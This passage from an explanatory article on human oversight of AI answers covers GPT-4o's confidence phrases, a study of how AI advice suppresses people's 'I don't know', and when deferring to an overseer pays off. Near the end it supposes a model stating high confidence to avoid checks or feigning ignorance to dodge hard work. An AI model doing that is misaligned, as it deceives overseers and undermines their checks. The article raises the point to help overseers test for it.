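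| Phrase | Human rating | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

For GPT-4o, "I think" was a better sign of a correct answer than "very likely". The extreme fitted values are hard to take literally, since some phrases may have been rare and the researchers fitted the values on only 300 questions from each collection. But on school mathematics problems, reading GPT-4o's phrases as people normally use them gave an AUROC of 0.41 for separating right from wrong answers, which is worse than guessing. Using the fitted values instead raised it to about 0.6. GPT-4o is now an old model, so an overseer would need to repeat the measurement for a current one.

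### Access to an answer makes people less willing to decline

Overseers need to recognize their own ignorance as well as the model's. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro report five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from a language model, and the researchers had chosen questions that this model almost always got wrong.

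| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live advice on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded advice on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4: automatic advice, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4: automatic advice, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

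When no money was at stake in the last three experiments, people without AI got 27.5 per cent of the questions right, while people with AI got 9.2 per cent right. The advice must therefore have replaced some right answers with wrong ones, as well as encouraging people to guess when they would otherwise have declined. In the second experiment, without money at stake, people without AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average, while people with AI rated theirs at 75.9.

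When money was at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one. The averages in the second experiment imply that people with AI lost about 38 cents over the six questions, while people without it lost about 8. The payments made people ask for advice less often and answer more accurately, but those with AI still declined to answer far less often than those without it.

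The researchers chose the questions to make the advice wrong, so the experiments don't show how people behave with a model that is usually right. They also didn't vary how confident the advice sounded. An "I don't know" from the model might make people more willing to say it themselves, which would be worth testing. In a related result, *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) found that when people new to a task disagreed with an AI system, those who switched to its suggestion lost less confidence than those who kept their own answer.

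In the earlier calculation, where the model is right 50 per cent of the time and a check carries a penalty of 0.1, deferring is worthwhile only if the person is right more than 60 per cent of the time. Someone who gets 90 per cent of facts right when working alone might do much worse after seeing the model's wrong answer. An organization should therefore measure its overseers' accuracy under the conditions in which they will work, or have them answer before they see the model's answer.

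### Errors that deferral misses

Confident errors don't trigger a handover. If a model assigns 99 per cent confidence to a wrong birth date, the formula puts the gain from deferring to the person in the example at 0.9 − 0.99 − 0.1 = −0.19. Since the answer is wrong, the true gain would be 0.9 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.8. Checking every confident answer usually takes too much effort, but it can be worthwhile when mistakes are serious. If 3 per cent of such answers are wrong and each mistake counts as a loss of 10, a perfectly reliable check prevents an average loss of 0.3, which is more than the 0.1 deducted for checking. In other settings, an overseer can check a random sample of confident answers to estimate how often they are wrong.

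A handover also doesn't help if the overseer is as ignorant as the model. If both have learned the same popular misconception, the person will confirm the wrong answer and may make everyone more confident in it. If the person is guessing, the check loses 0.1, as it does for a coin toss. The model's doubt is then a reason to find a better source or a different expert.

"I don't know" is informative only if a model gives this reply more often to questions it can't answer. Suppose a model can't answer 200 of 1,000 questions. If it replies "I don't know" to 180 of those and to 80 of the others, about 69 per cent of these replies are true. If it gave the same 260 replies at random, only about 20 per cent would be true, because it can't answer 20 per cent of the questions. A model could also learn to state high confidence to avoid checks, or to claim ignorance to avoid difficult work.

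Current agents' reports about themselves are not reliable enough to accept without testing. Lin and colleagues examined four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. An overseer can test a model's honesty by checking some of the questions it declined as well as some it answered.
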